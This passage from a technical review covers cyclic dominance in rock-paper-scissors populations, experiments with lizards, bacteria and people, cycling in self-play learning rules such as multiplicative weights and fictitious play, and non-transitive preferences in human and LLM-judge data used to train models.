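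May and Leonard themselves called this behaviour biological "nonsense". In the model, a species' share can keep falling forever, which is impossible for a species made up of whole animals. They concluded that after a few cycles a real population would consist of a single species.

### Why finite populations lose strategies

Even closed orbits do not prevent extinctions in a finite population. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, studied N individuals who meet in random pairs, where the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. This rule gives closed orbits in an infinite population, but in a finite one each random meeting moves the population onto a slightly larger or smaller orbit.

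Nothing pulls the population back, so it drifts at random from orbit to orbit until it reaches an edge, where one strategy disappears and the cycle ends. If scissors disappears, nothing beats paper, so paper eliminates rock.

Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that in a population of N individuals, the first extinction takes about 0.62N units of time on average, where one unit is the time in which each individual interacts once on average. For a population of 1,000, that is about 620 units. Their simulations with 100, 200 and 500 individuals closely matched the predicted chance of extinction over time.

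When a is greater than b, the inward pull works against chance. Claussen and Traulsen calculated the population size at which the two balance. In one version of their model, individuals compare payoffs in pairs and tend to copy the one who earned more. With a set to 1, the critical size is 21/[w(1 − b)], where w is the strength of selection. For b = 0.8 and w = 1, this is 105. Larger populations tend to move towards coexistence and smaller ones towards the edges. As b approaches 1, the critical size grows without limit because the inward pull vanishes. Above the critical size, extinction remains possible but unlikely within any reasonable time.

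When a is less than b, chance and the outward spiral both push strategies toward extinction, and a larger population gives little protection. The rarest strategy's share falls exponentially, so making the population ten times larger only adds a fixed amount of time before that share is less than one individual.

*Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), a review by Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, describes a "law of the weakest" for well-mixed populations where winners replace losers at unequal rates. The strategy that replaces its victims most slowly is the most likely to survive. If rock is slow to eliminate scissors, for example, plenty of scissors remain to eliminate paper, which is the only threat to rock.

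### What mutation, space and movement change

Mutation stops shares from falling to zero and brings back strategies that have disappeared. Szolnoki and colleagues add it to a version of May and Leonard's model in which winners kill losers, leaving empty places that individuals reproduce into. If killing and reproduction both happen at rate 1, the population settles at equal shares when the mutation rate to each of the other two types is above 1/24, or about 0.042. Below that rate, the population goes round a cycle of fixed size and length, and the periods of near-monopoly stop getting longer.

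Space limits which individuals can meet. In *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games* (2007), Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey placed three species on a square grid where each site held at most one individual. An individual could kill a neighbour of the species it beats, reproduce into an empty neighbouring site, move to an empty site or swap places with a neighbour. In a well-mixed population, these rules make the species' numbers oscillate more and more widely, leading to extinction.

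On the grid, the outcome depended on how much individuals moved. When they moved little, all three species survived and formed rotating spiral waves, with each species spreading into areas held by the one it beats. Different parts of the grid were at different stages of the cycle, so a species that had almost vanished in one place was common in another.

More movement made the spirals larger, with their width proportional to the square root of mobility. Above a threshold mobility, the spirals no longer fitted on the grid, and one species took over. With killing and reproduction at rate 1, an individual at the threshold typically explored about 0.045% of the total area per unit of time. The transition became sharper as the grid size increased from 20 × 20 to 200 × 200 sites.

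For bacteria on a Petri dish 10 centimetres across, the researchers estimated the threshold at about 500 square micrometres per second. *E. coli* can explore more than 1,000 square micrometres per second in very soft agar, the jelly it grows on, but less in firmer agar. An experiment should therefore be able to produce both outcomes, though this was a prediction from the model rather than an observation.

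Long-distance contacts, like movement, can end coexistence. Szolnoki and colleagues report that a few random links between distant sites are enough to make the strategies' shares oscillate across the whole population. With enough such links, the swings grow until only one strategy survives.

### Lizards and bacteria

Claussen and Traulsen describe how three types of male side-blotched lizard in California, which differ in throat colour, compete for females. Orange-throated males hold large territories with several females. Yellow-throated males hold no territory and sneak matings with females that orange males cannot watch closely. Blue-throated males guard a single female and keep yellow males away. Once yellow males are rare, orange males do best again.

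In *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996), Sinervo and Lively tracked the shares of the three types in the field for six years and found that they oscillated. Under the payoffs estimated for the lizards, the shares should move inward toward a stable mix of all three types. For these payoffs, Claussen and Traulsen put the critical population size at only about 20 under strong selection, so small local populations could keep all three. Six years is too short to show whether the oscillations were dying down, and changes in the weather or food supply could keep restarting them.

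Researchers can produce a cycle in the laboratory with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain makes a poison, colicin, and is immune to it. A second is resistant but makes no poison, and a third is sensitive. The poison-maker kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth, and the resistant strain outgrows the poison-maker because making poison slows growth more.

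In 2002 Kerr and colleagues grew the three strains together in flasks and on Petri dishes. In the flasks, where the bacteria mixed freely, two strains always died out. Only the sensitive strain could outgrow the resistant one, so once the poison had killed off the sensitive strain, the resistant strain took over. On the Petri dishes, where the bacteria competed mainly with their neighbours, the strains formed separate patches and all three survived.

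The flasks lost strains much too quickly for chance alone to explain. Reichenbach and colleagues (2006) thought the result agreed with their model of extinction by chance, but by their own formula, even a million bacteria dividing ten times a day would take around 170 years to lose a strain. Claussen and Traulsen's reading fits better because it places the strains' payoffs on the outward side, where a population loses strategies quickly however large it is.

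In 2004, Kirkup and Riley tested the competition in living animals, using bacteria in the intestines of mice that shared cages. As Szolnoki and colleagues recount, the bacteria mix well inside each mouse, as they would in a flask rather than on a dish. All three strains still persisted because bacteria passed from mouse to mouse. This is consistent with the finding that too much movement destroys diversity, because the mice are separate compartments and bacteria move between them only occasionally. A strain that has lost in one mouse can survive in another and return later, as long as bacteria don't move between mice so often that the whole cage becomes well mixed.

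### People playing rock-paper-scissors

People can reason about the game, and in its Nash equilibrium they choose at random. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, tested whether groups of people cycle anyway. They divided 360 students into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds, with new random pairs in every round. After each round, players saw only their own payoff and the two moves in their own match. They earned cash in proportion to their payoffs.

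Players scored 0 for a loss, 1 for a tie and 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100 for a win, depending on the group. Subtracting 1 from every payoff leaves the replicator equation unchanged and gives the form used above, with b = 1 and a equal to the win payoff minus 1. The five settings therefore cover all three regimes.

The researchers dropped one group whose members rarely changed their moves. In the other 59, players chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, which is close to the equilibrium. But from round to round, most groups drifted from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again. On balance, 48 groups cycled in this direction and 11 in the other.

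| Payoff for a win | Replicator equation predicts | Turns per 100 rounds | Turns predicted from players' habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | outward spiral | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | closed orbits | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 4 | inward spiral | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 9 | inward spiral | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | inward spiral | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The last column comes from a simple model of how players responded to the previous round. Winners tended to repeat their move. In all settings except 1.1, losers were most likely to switch to the move that would have beaten their last opponent. When rock is common, most losers have just played scissors against it, so they tend to switch to paper, and paper becomes common next. This switch is a best response to the last opponent, the same rule that leads from G1 to G2 to G3. The model's predictions match the observed cycles closely partly because Wang and colleagues measured players' habits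 in the same groups whose cycles the model then predicted.

Cycling in every setting does not refute the replicator equation. The researchers counted turns around the point of equal shares, regardless of how far the group was from it. A population that spirals inward still turns around that point, and in a group of six, the players' random choices keep pushing the group away from it. The count therefore shows that groups cycle, but not whether their swings grow or shrink. It also shows that a group can keep cycling while its average choices look like an equilibrium.

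Other experiments have given mixed results. Wang and colleagues cite one by Cason and co-workers that found persistent cycles when players could change their move at any moment and see the whole group's choices, but little or no sign of cycles when everyone moved in rounds. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of statistic. In *Cyclic motions in Dekel-Scotchmer Game Experiments*, Wang (2013) reanalysed four earlier experiments that added a fourth move to rock, paper and scissors. Each had three sessions with 12 players and about 80 rounds, and the original researchers had reported no cycles. Wang averaged the rotation from each round to the next and found cycling in the expected direction in all four. However, the tests counted successive rounds of a session as separate observations, which may overstate the certainty of the result.

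### What carries over to trained models

The payoff conditions apply to anything that spreads in proportion to its success, including models. If agents' win rates form a cycle and the more successful agents become more numerous, their population should behave like the ones described here. In a small population, some strategies should disappear by chance, and the survivor may not even be a strong one. Keeping agents in separate groups that rarely exchange opponents might preserve the variety of strategies, as the separate mice did, but whether this works for trained agents has to be tested.

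However, a lineage of models is often not a population, because there may be only one current model at a time. If that model varies its behaviour, its probabilities of using each strategy can replace the population shares, and the replicator equation then describes a standard learning algorithm. Chance can still remove a strategy in a sense, because a strategy with a very low probability may never appear in the training data, and the model then cannot learn from its successes.

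A model that always plays the same way is like a population with a single strategy, which never changes under the replicator equation. Cycling then depends entirely on how training produces the next model. Training a best response from scratch each time also removes the reason for near-monopolies to keep getting longer, because the next strategy does not have to recover from a tiny share. How long each strategy lasts depends on how long it takes to train its counter.

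Variation also arises differently in AI training. In the mutation models above, a type changes into the others at a fixed rate, whether or not the change helps. Training searches for changes that improve results against the current opponent, so it can rediscover a lost strategy as soon as that strategy becomes useful again. But this search also pushes each generation towards a strategy that beats the last one, which drives the cycle. In games of skill, it can also find strategies outside the cycle, including ones that beat every strategy in it.

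The largest practical difference is that developers can store old checkpoints and reload them unchanged. In a closed population, an extinct strategy returns only through mutation or migration. Gaunersdorfer notes that when a missing type returns to a population on the outward spiral, the cycle continues. Reloading an old model as one more competitor could have the same result. To stop the cycle, developers have to change what the next generation trains against.

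## Why learning against the current opponent can go in circles

Suppose a single model plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities x, y and z. These probabilities are its policy. After each round of games against a copy of itself, training raises the probabilities of the moves that did well. The copy changes too, so the model is always learning to beat a policy that its opponent will no longer have in the next round.

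### Multiplicative weights

A common rule for such training is multiplicative weights. As before, a strategy's payoff uᵢ is its win rate against the current opponent minus 50%. The rule multiplies each probability by e^(ηuᵢ), where η is the step size, and divides the results by their sum Z, the normalizer, so that they add up to 1:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ e^(ηuᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ xⱼ e^(ηuⱼ)

For a small step, e^(ηuᵢ) is about 1 + ηuᵢ and Z is about 1 + ηū, where ū is the policy's average payoff. The probability xᵢ therefore changes by about ηxᵢ(uᵢ − ū). Dividing by η gives the replicator equation.

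If payoffs stayed constant for a time η, the replicator equation would take the policy to exactly xᵢ′. In self-play, payoffs change because the opponent's policy changes too. A multiplicative-weights step uses the payoffs from the start of the step throughout, so the policy drifts to the outside of the curved path that the replicator equation would follow.

### Why every step leads outward

The distance from the equal mixture can be measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for three strategies is

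D = −⅓ ln(27xyz)

D is zero at the equal mixture and grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. It depends only on the product xyz, which the replicator equation keeps constant in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, so D never changes in continuous time.

With finite steps it always grows. Taking logarithms of the update gives ln xᵢ′ = ln xᵢ + ηuᵢ − ln Z. Averaging this over the three strategies gives

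D′ − D = ln Z − (η/3)(u₁ + u₂ + u₃)

The three payoffs add up to zero against any opponent, because whatever one strategy gains from the opponent's rock, another loses. The change in D is therefore exactly ln Z. By Jensen's inequality, an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so

Z ≥ e^(η(xu₁ + yu₂ + zu₃)) = e⁰ = 1

The exponent is zero because it contains the policy's payoff against a copy of itself. So ln Z is never negative, and when all three strategies are in use, it is zero only if they are mixed equally.

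For example, suppose the winning strategy wins 90% of the time, so payoffs are ±0.4, and the step size is 2.5. With a mix of 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the payoffs are −0.04, 0.12 and −0.08. The rule multiplies the probabilities by 0.905, 1.350 and 0.819. The new values add up to 1.021, and D rises by ln 1.021, or 0.021.

| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors | D | Win rate against previous policy | Best opponent's win rate |
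|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.070 | | 62.0% |
| 1 | 44.3% | 39.7% | 16.0% | 0.091 | 51.7% | 61.3% |
| 2 | 34.0% | 51.1% | 14.9% | 0.120 | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| 3 | 22.9% | 60.0% | 17.1% | 0.151 | 52.4% | 64.8% |

Every policy beats the one before it, which multiplicative weights guarantees unless the earlier policy is the equal mixture. But by step 7 the policy is 69% scissors and wins only 46.9% of games against the policy it started from. The last column is also misleading over a short stretch, because the best opponent's win rate falls for two steps while the policy moves away from equilibrium.

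Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. For small η, ln Z is about η²/2 times the variance of the payoffs, so halving the step size cuts the drift per step to a quarter. Training then needs twice as many steps to turn through the same angle, so the drift per turn is halved.

*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proved that the KL divergence never falls in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every strategy, even if step sizes differ between players or decrease over time. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) showed that with a constant step size, play ends up at the boundary, where some probabilities vanish. Cheung also proved that if the equilibrium is also unique and the steps are small enough, play does not settle on one strategy, because at least two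 strategies rise above some fixed probability infinitely often and also fall arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. This resembles the near-monopolies of the outward spiral in populations, but here finite steps produce it in a game where gains and losses balance exactly.

### Recurrence and chaos

As the step size approaches zero, the outward drift disappears but the rotation remains. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies two learners that each keep a running total of what every strategy would have earned so far. Each plays the policy with the highest total payoff after subtracting a penalty, called a regularizer, that favours mixing. Depending on the penalty, this rule can give the replicator equation or a form of gradient learning.

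They proved that in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every strategy, almost every starting point is recurrent. The learners come back as close as one likes to where they began, and do so infinitely often. The proof rests on two properties of the running totals:

- A strategy's total grows at a rate set by the opponent's policy, not by the learner's own. As a result, a cloud of nearby starting points can change shape but keeps its volume, so it can't shrink to a point.
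- A quantity closely related to the KL divergence stays constant, which stops the differences between totals from growing without limit.

Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a volume-preserving flow in a bounded region must keep returning to where it has been.

If no equilibrium uses every strategy, the learners abandon the strategies that appear in no equilibrium and keep circling among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each side plays just one strategy. In a game with both transitive and cyclic parts, early training could therefore bring real progress by eliminating bad strategies, before the learners end up only circling.

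Players can return close to their starting strategies without repeating the same path. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) simulated two players each learning rock-paper-scissors by the replicator equation. A win scored 1 and a loss −1. A tie gave ε to one player and −ε to the other, as when two broadcasters show the same kind of programme and viewers prefer one of them.

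The paths were regular when ε was zero. For five starting points at each setting, the researchers measured how quickly tiny differences in the starting point grew. Three of the five paths were chaotic at ε = 0.25 and four at ε = 0.5. In the fastest case, a tiny difference doubled about every 11 units of time. Regular and chaotic paths were finely interwoven, so nobody could tell in advance which kind a given starting point would produce. On every path, the players' long-run average payoffs matched those at equilibrium, though with larger swings along the way.

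Learning in finite steps produces chaos even without unequal ties. Cheung and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* that under multiplicative weights with a constant step size, the volume of a small cloud of running totals grows exponentially instead of staying the same. This happens even in matching pennies, a game with two strategies per player. The result suggests that two training runs with almost identical starting points can reach different places in the cycle, and that stopping a little earlier or later could produce a quite different model.

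Adding players seems to make stability rarer. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) found that in games with random payoffs and many possible actions, the range of settings in which learning converges shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows.

### Fictitious play

In each round of fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player chooses a best response to an equal mixture of all the opponent's past choices, rather than to the latest choice alone. For model generations, this means training each new model against all of its predecessors. Prioritized fictitious self-play, a variant used in some game-playing leagues, weights the predecessors unequally.

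Suppose both sides start with rock and switch only when another choice would do strictly better against the opponent's past choices. They play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on. Each run is longer than the last because there are more past choices to outweigh. The cycling never stops, but the mixture of all past choices approaches equal thirds. After ten runs, or 136 rounds, it is 40.4% rock, 26.5% paper and 33.1% scissors. If the stronger choice in each pairing wins 90% of games, the best opponent wins 52.9% against this mixture, compared with 90% against a player who uses only the latest choice, rock.

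Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the amount an opponent can gain against the average shrinks to zero. The proof considers long stretches of play. If every strategy becomes a best response at some point in a stretch, the running totals cannot have moved far apart. If some strategy never does, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without it, for which the result already holds. In some games with many equilibria, the average keeps moving among them forever, according to *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026), but its exploitability still shrinks to zero.

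But convergence can be very slow. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability falls in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that every zero-sum game does at least this well. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) gave a counterexample with ten strategies per player, in which halving the exploitability takes eight times as many rounds. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) proved that the rate can be arbitrarily slow. In their game with 76 strategies, each halving takes 256 times as many rounds. They designed these games to be hard, so the result doesn't show that typical games are this slow.

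Outside zero-sum games, even the average strategy can fail to converge. Shapley published the standard counterexample in 1964. Each of two players picks a number from 1 to 3. The row player scores a point for matching the column player. The column player scores a point for playing 3 against 1, 1 against 2, or 2 against 3. In the other three cases neither scores, so both players want to avoid them.

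When both players start with 1, the row player wins. The column player eventually switches to 3, the row player follows, the column player switches to 2, and so on. The length of each run of unchanged choices approaches 1.466 times that of the one before, so runs get about ten times longer with every full cycle. Because the latest runs always make up a large part of the history, each strategy's share of all the choices so far keeps swinging between about 13% and 59% instead of settling at a third.

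Shapley showed that the failure occurs across a class of games and does not depend on how players break ties. The failure matters for safety training like the kind Paulus and colleagues proposed, because the attacker and defender there don't play a zero-sum game. Training each side against the other's full history may still work in that setting, but Robinson's theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### The average and the last iterate

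The last iterate is the model that training ends with, and the average is the mixture of all the models along the way. The average can be good while the last iterate gets worse.

In self-play, a policy's payoff against its own copy is always zero. If the best fixed strategy would have earned an average of 0.03 per round against the whole sequence of policies, the learner's regret, which is how much less it earned than that strategy, is 0.03 per round. The same strategy would also earn 0.03 against the average of those policies, and no opponent could earn more. Any learning rule whose regret goes to zero therefore has an average policy that approaches equilibrium, whatever the individual policies do.

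*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* analyzes gradient learning with two strategies per player. After a suitable change of coordinates, the running totals circle the equilibrium and move outward by a constant distance with each full circle. Larger circles take proportionally longer, so the distance after t rounds grows in proportion to √t. Dividing by t gives an average regret that shrinks like 1/√t.

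Using the average means keeping every model and choosing one at random for each game or request. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call this prohibitive for large language models because of the storage and computation needed. Averaging the networks' weights does not give the same result, because a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights. For example, averaging the weights of a network that plays rock and one that plays scissors could produce a network that plays paper. A developer could train one network to imitate the mixture, but this adds a training stage and introduces its own errors.

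Someone who deploys one network therefore needs the last iterate to converge. Picking a better checkpoint from the same run has limited benefit, because on the outward spiral the policy closest to equilibrium in KL divergence is the initial one.

### Three ways to damp the rotation

The rotation persists because nothing pulls the policy inward, and finite steps add a small outward push. An anchor supplies the missing pull. It is a fixed reference policy r, and each update mixes some of it back in:

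xᵢ′ ∝ xᵢ^(1−ηβ) rᵢ^(ηβ) e^(ηuᵢ)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β sets the anchor's strength. From the starting policy in the table, a plain step raises D from 0.070 to 0.091. With the equal mixture as the anchor and ηβ = 0.3, the same step lowers D to 0.059. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) proves for a related update that if the steps are small enough, the KL divergence from the point of convergence shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each step. The pull is proportional to η and the outward push is proportional to η², so the pull is stronger when η is small.

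The regularizers that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied don't have this effect because they let payoffs accumulate at full weight, whereas an anchor makes old payoffs count for less with every step.

The drawback is that the anchor shifts the point where training converges. In practice nobody knows the equilibrium, so the anchor is usually some earlier model. If the anchor were the starting policy in the table, with the same strength, training would settle at 33.5% rock, 40.1% paper and 26.4% scissors. The best opponent wins 52.8% of games against this mixture, compared with 62% against the anchor. Weakening the pull toward the anchor reduces the bias but also the damping. Replacing the anchor with the latest policy after training has settled can reduce the bias further, but replacing it at every step removes the pull altogether. This fits the finding of Chen, He and colleagues that preference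 optimization can oscillate when the reference policy tracks the current model closely.

An optimistic step does not move the equilibrium. It replaces the current payoffs with a forecast that assumes they will change by as much as they did last time, so it uses 2u(now) − u(before) where plain multiplicative weights uses u(now). Because the payoffs are rotating, the forecast points slightly further round the circle, which turns the step toward the equilibrium. In the game from the table, with a step size of 1, a plain step near the equal mixture raises D by about 5%, while an optimistic one lowers it by about 6%. At the table's step size of 2.5, the forecast overshoots so far that D no longer shrinks.

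*Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018) showed that optimistic steps keep reducing the KL divergence until the policy is near equilibrium. But Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) proved in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* that the number of steps this takes can grow exponentially with 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. If some strategy is rare at equilibrium, the policy spends many steps near the boundary, where each step barely reduces the divergence.

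In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) obtained a milder, polynomial dependence for symmetric games in which one policy plays itself. A language model has so many possible responses that some equilibrium probabilities are bound to be tiny, so even a polynomial dependence could make convergence slow.

In an extragradient step, the learner takes a trial step, measures the payoffs against the trial policy, then returns to the original policy and updates it using those payoffs. In the example, the trial policy is the one at step 1 of the table. Using the payoffs against that policy to update the starting policy gives 40.1% rock, 40.5% paper and 19.4% scissors, and D falls from 0.070 to 0.054.

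The reversal follows from the earlier proof. The change in D is still ln Z, but the exponent in Jensen's inequality now contains the original policy's payoff against the trial policy. The original policy loses that match, so the exponent is negative and Z can fall below 1. Using a trial policy requires a second measurement of payoffs at each step, which the optimistic version avoids by reusing the previous measurement.

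Developers can combine these devices. Zhou and colleagues, for example, use an extragradient step with an anchor to train language models on preferences. In their analysis, random errors in the measured payoffs don't change the speed of convergence, but the policy ends up only near the equilibrium, and how near depends on the size of the errors. These guarantees also assume a fixed list of strategies whose probabilities can be adjusted separately. In a neural network, changing one response's probability also changes others, and training can produce strategies that were not in the payoff matrix.

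## Whether the preferences used in training are cyclic

Learning against the current opponent goes in circles only if the payoffs contain a cycle. In preference optimization, the payoffs are judgements, made by people or predicted by a model, about which of two responses is better. In either case, it is not obvious that the judgements would form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

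### Two sources of cyclic preference

A single judge can produce a cycle by weighing several qualities inconsistently. Suppose answer A has no errors but is hard to read, B has one error and is clearer, and C has two errors and is the clearest. The judge overlooks a difference of one error and picks the clearer answer, so B beats A and C beats B. But the judge doesn't overlook a difference of two errors, so A beats C. If each round of training made answers slightly clearer but added one error, every generation would beat its predecessor, and only a comparison with an older generation would show that the answers had become worse by the same judge's standards.

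In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported cycles of this kind in people's choices between gambles. People chose the gamble with the larger prize when the odds were nearly equal, and the one with the better odds when the difference in odds was clear.

A group can produce a cycle even if every member is consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose three raters rank a brief, a thorough and a cautious response to the same prompt:

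| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | brief | thorough | cautious |
| Rater 2 | thorough | cautious | brief |
| Rater 3 | cautious | brief | thorough |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer the brief response to the thorough one, raters 1 and 2 prefer the thorough one to the cautious one, and raters 2 and 3 prefer the cautious one to the brief one. Each of these preferences has a two-to-one majority, and together they form a cycle.

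### Why one reward per response cannot fit a cycle

The standard reward model is a Bradley-Terry model that rates responses instead of players. Its ratings, called rewards, cannot reproduce a cycle, because each response would need a higher reward than the next, and the last a higher reward than the first. This is true whether the cycle comes from Condorcet's three raters or from the judge who overlooks single errors.

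Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't let a single reward function represent a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there are no ties, a reward function can match every majority preference only if those preferences contain no cycle. A separate reward for each rater would fit Condorcet's example, because each rater has a consistent ranking, but it would not fit the inconsistent judge.

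*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that what a Bradley-Terry model learns from a cycle depends on which pairs the raters compared. If all three pairs appear equally often, the model predicts 50% for comparisons that split 67 to 33, as Elo does for rock-paper-scissors. If nobody compared the brief response with the cautious one, the model multiplies the odds from the other two pairs and predicts that brief beats cautious at four to one, or 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. Training on this reward would favour brief responses, although two of the three raters prefer the cautious one.

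Some cycles do not affect where training should end. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which three form a cycle but the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the votes. The only Nash equilibrium is to give the fourth response every time. They prove that an equilibrium with a single response exists exactly when one response beats all the others.

They also estimate how often cycles should occur. When they randomly drew the shares of raters holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the draws produced a majority cycle. With more responses, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast, provided that raters draw their rankings independently and the responses' chances of ranking highly don't differ too much. But both results rest on assumptions about how rankings are distributed, and real raters who share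 standards may agree far more often. The theorem for larger sets also requires only one cycle among what may be thousands of responses, even if a single vote decides it, so it doesn't show that a typical trio is cyclic.

### Cycles in the judgements of language models

Language models now do much of the judging, and researchers can ask them for every comparison they need. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares other models' responses to 805 prompts. They chose trios of models with similar or widely differing abilities and counted the prompts on which the judge's preferences were non-transitive.

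| Models compared | Judge: GPT-4-Turbo | Judge: GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| A far ahead of B, B close to C | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| A close to B, B far ahead of C | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| A close to B, B close to C | 8.45% | 20.87% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the rate of cycles was highest when all three models were close in ability. Each row covers only one trio, but the same pattern appeared across trios drawn from 20 models. This matters for successive generations, which are usually close in ability. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate hardly depended on which models were compared and was not far below the 25% that coin flips would give. Both judges date from 2023, and a stronger current judge might produce fewer cycles.

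Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt, is part of the cause. Xu and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, swapping the order reversed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of prompts. Cycles were much more common on such prompts with both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. With GPT-4-Turbo, some cycles remained even where order made no difference.

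The remedies had mixed results. Averaging over both orders, rather than choosing one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's rate by 17% to 44% but slightly raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria helped a little. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, and allowing ties made both problems worse.

When Xu and colleagues averaged preferences over all prompts and both orders of presenting the answers, they found no cycles among the 1,140 possible trios of the 20 models, despite the cycles on individual prompts. A few cycles between models appeared when they asked for each comparison only once, with the answers in a random order. In the average, consistent judgements on most prompts outweigh the cycles on the rest, and cycles that run in opposite directions on different prompts cancel out.

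A generation could beat all earlier ones on average even if preferences between the generations' answers to some prompts are cyclic. Preference optimization compares responses to the same prompt, so these cycles can affect training even if the overall win rates are transitive.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a much higher 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but they measured something different. For each prompt, they drew arrows between seven models' responses to show which the judge preferred, and treated a pair as tied if swapping the order of the two responses changed the verdict. The 68% is the share of responses that belong to a group of three or more in which arrows or ties lead from every member to every other, excluding groups that consist only of ties. If A beats C and B ties with both, all three count, although there is no cycle of wins. A single long loop can also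 make all seven responses count at once.

They then trained a smaller judge on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. Removing verdicts that conflicted with a ranking by number of wins, about 20% of the data, lowered the smaller judge's rate from 64% to 51% on average. Removing a random 20% had little effect. The filter also discards at least one verdict from every pair whose result depended on the order in which the answers were shown, so some of the improvement may come from weaker position bias. Filtering raised the judge's agreement with human raters by only 0.6 percentage points, to 67.1%.

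### The shortage of human data

Few studies appear to have directly counted cycles in people's judgements of model responses. Counting them requires comparing all three pairs among the same three responses, and many preference datasets contain only one pair per prompt. When raters score or rank several responses, each rater's answers are transitive by design, so cycles can appear only in the majority's preferences.

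A reliable count would also require many ratings. Even in Condorcet's example, where every contest splits two to one, researchers would need about 70 ratings per pair, or 210 per trio, to have an 80% chance of detecting each preference.

The indirect evidence is ambiguous. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of human scores, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that typical raters often treated similar prompts inconsistently. Yu and colleagues cite agreement between human raters as low as 65.7%. Disagreement between raters can produce Condorcet cycles, but random errors on close calls would also explain both findings. One rating per model doesn't exactly fit the Chatbot Arena votes discussed earlier, but that doesn't establish that the votes contain a cycle.

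Cycles are easy to find when each metric counts as a vote between models. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, using six metrics that included accuracy, running time and output length. In 51 subjects, at least one set of three metrics produced a majority cycle among three models. This doesn't show how common cycles are, because the search covered every set of three metrics and counted a subject as cyclic if any set produced a cycle. It does suggest that a judge who prefers whichever model wins on most criteria could produce cycles without making any errors.

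Developers may remove cycles from preference data before anyone measures how common they are. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for clusters of contradictory comparisons and corrects or down-weights those that conflict with a reward model tested on human-verified labels. It then trains a Bradley-Terry model on the result. This makes sense if the contradictions are mistakes, but it could also erase real disagreement between groups of raters.

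### Preference models with a cyclic part

Other researchers keep the contradictions and change the model. The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduced, replaces the single reward with a position on one or more planes, much like the multidimensional ratings for Go programs. On one plane, with every response at the same distance from the centre, the log-odds that one response beats another are

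s = λ sin θ

where θ is the angle between them, measured from the centre, and λ sets the strength of preferences for that prompt. With more planes, the model adds up their scores. For Condorcet's three responses, angles of 120° and λ = 0.8 give log-odds of 0.69, which is a win rate of two thirds in every contest around the cycle. The model processes each response only once, whereas a model that reads responses in pairs has to process every pair.

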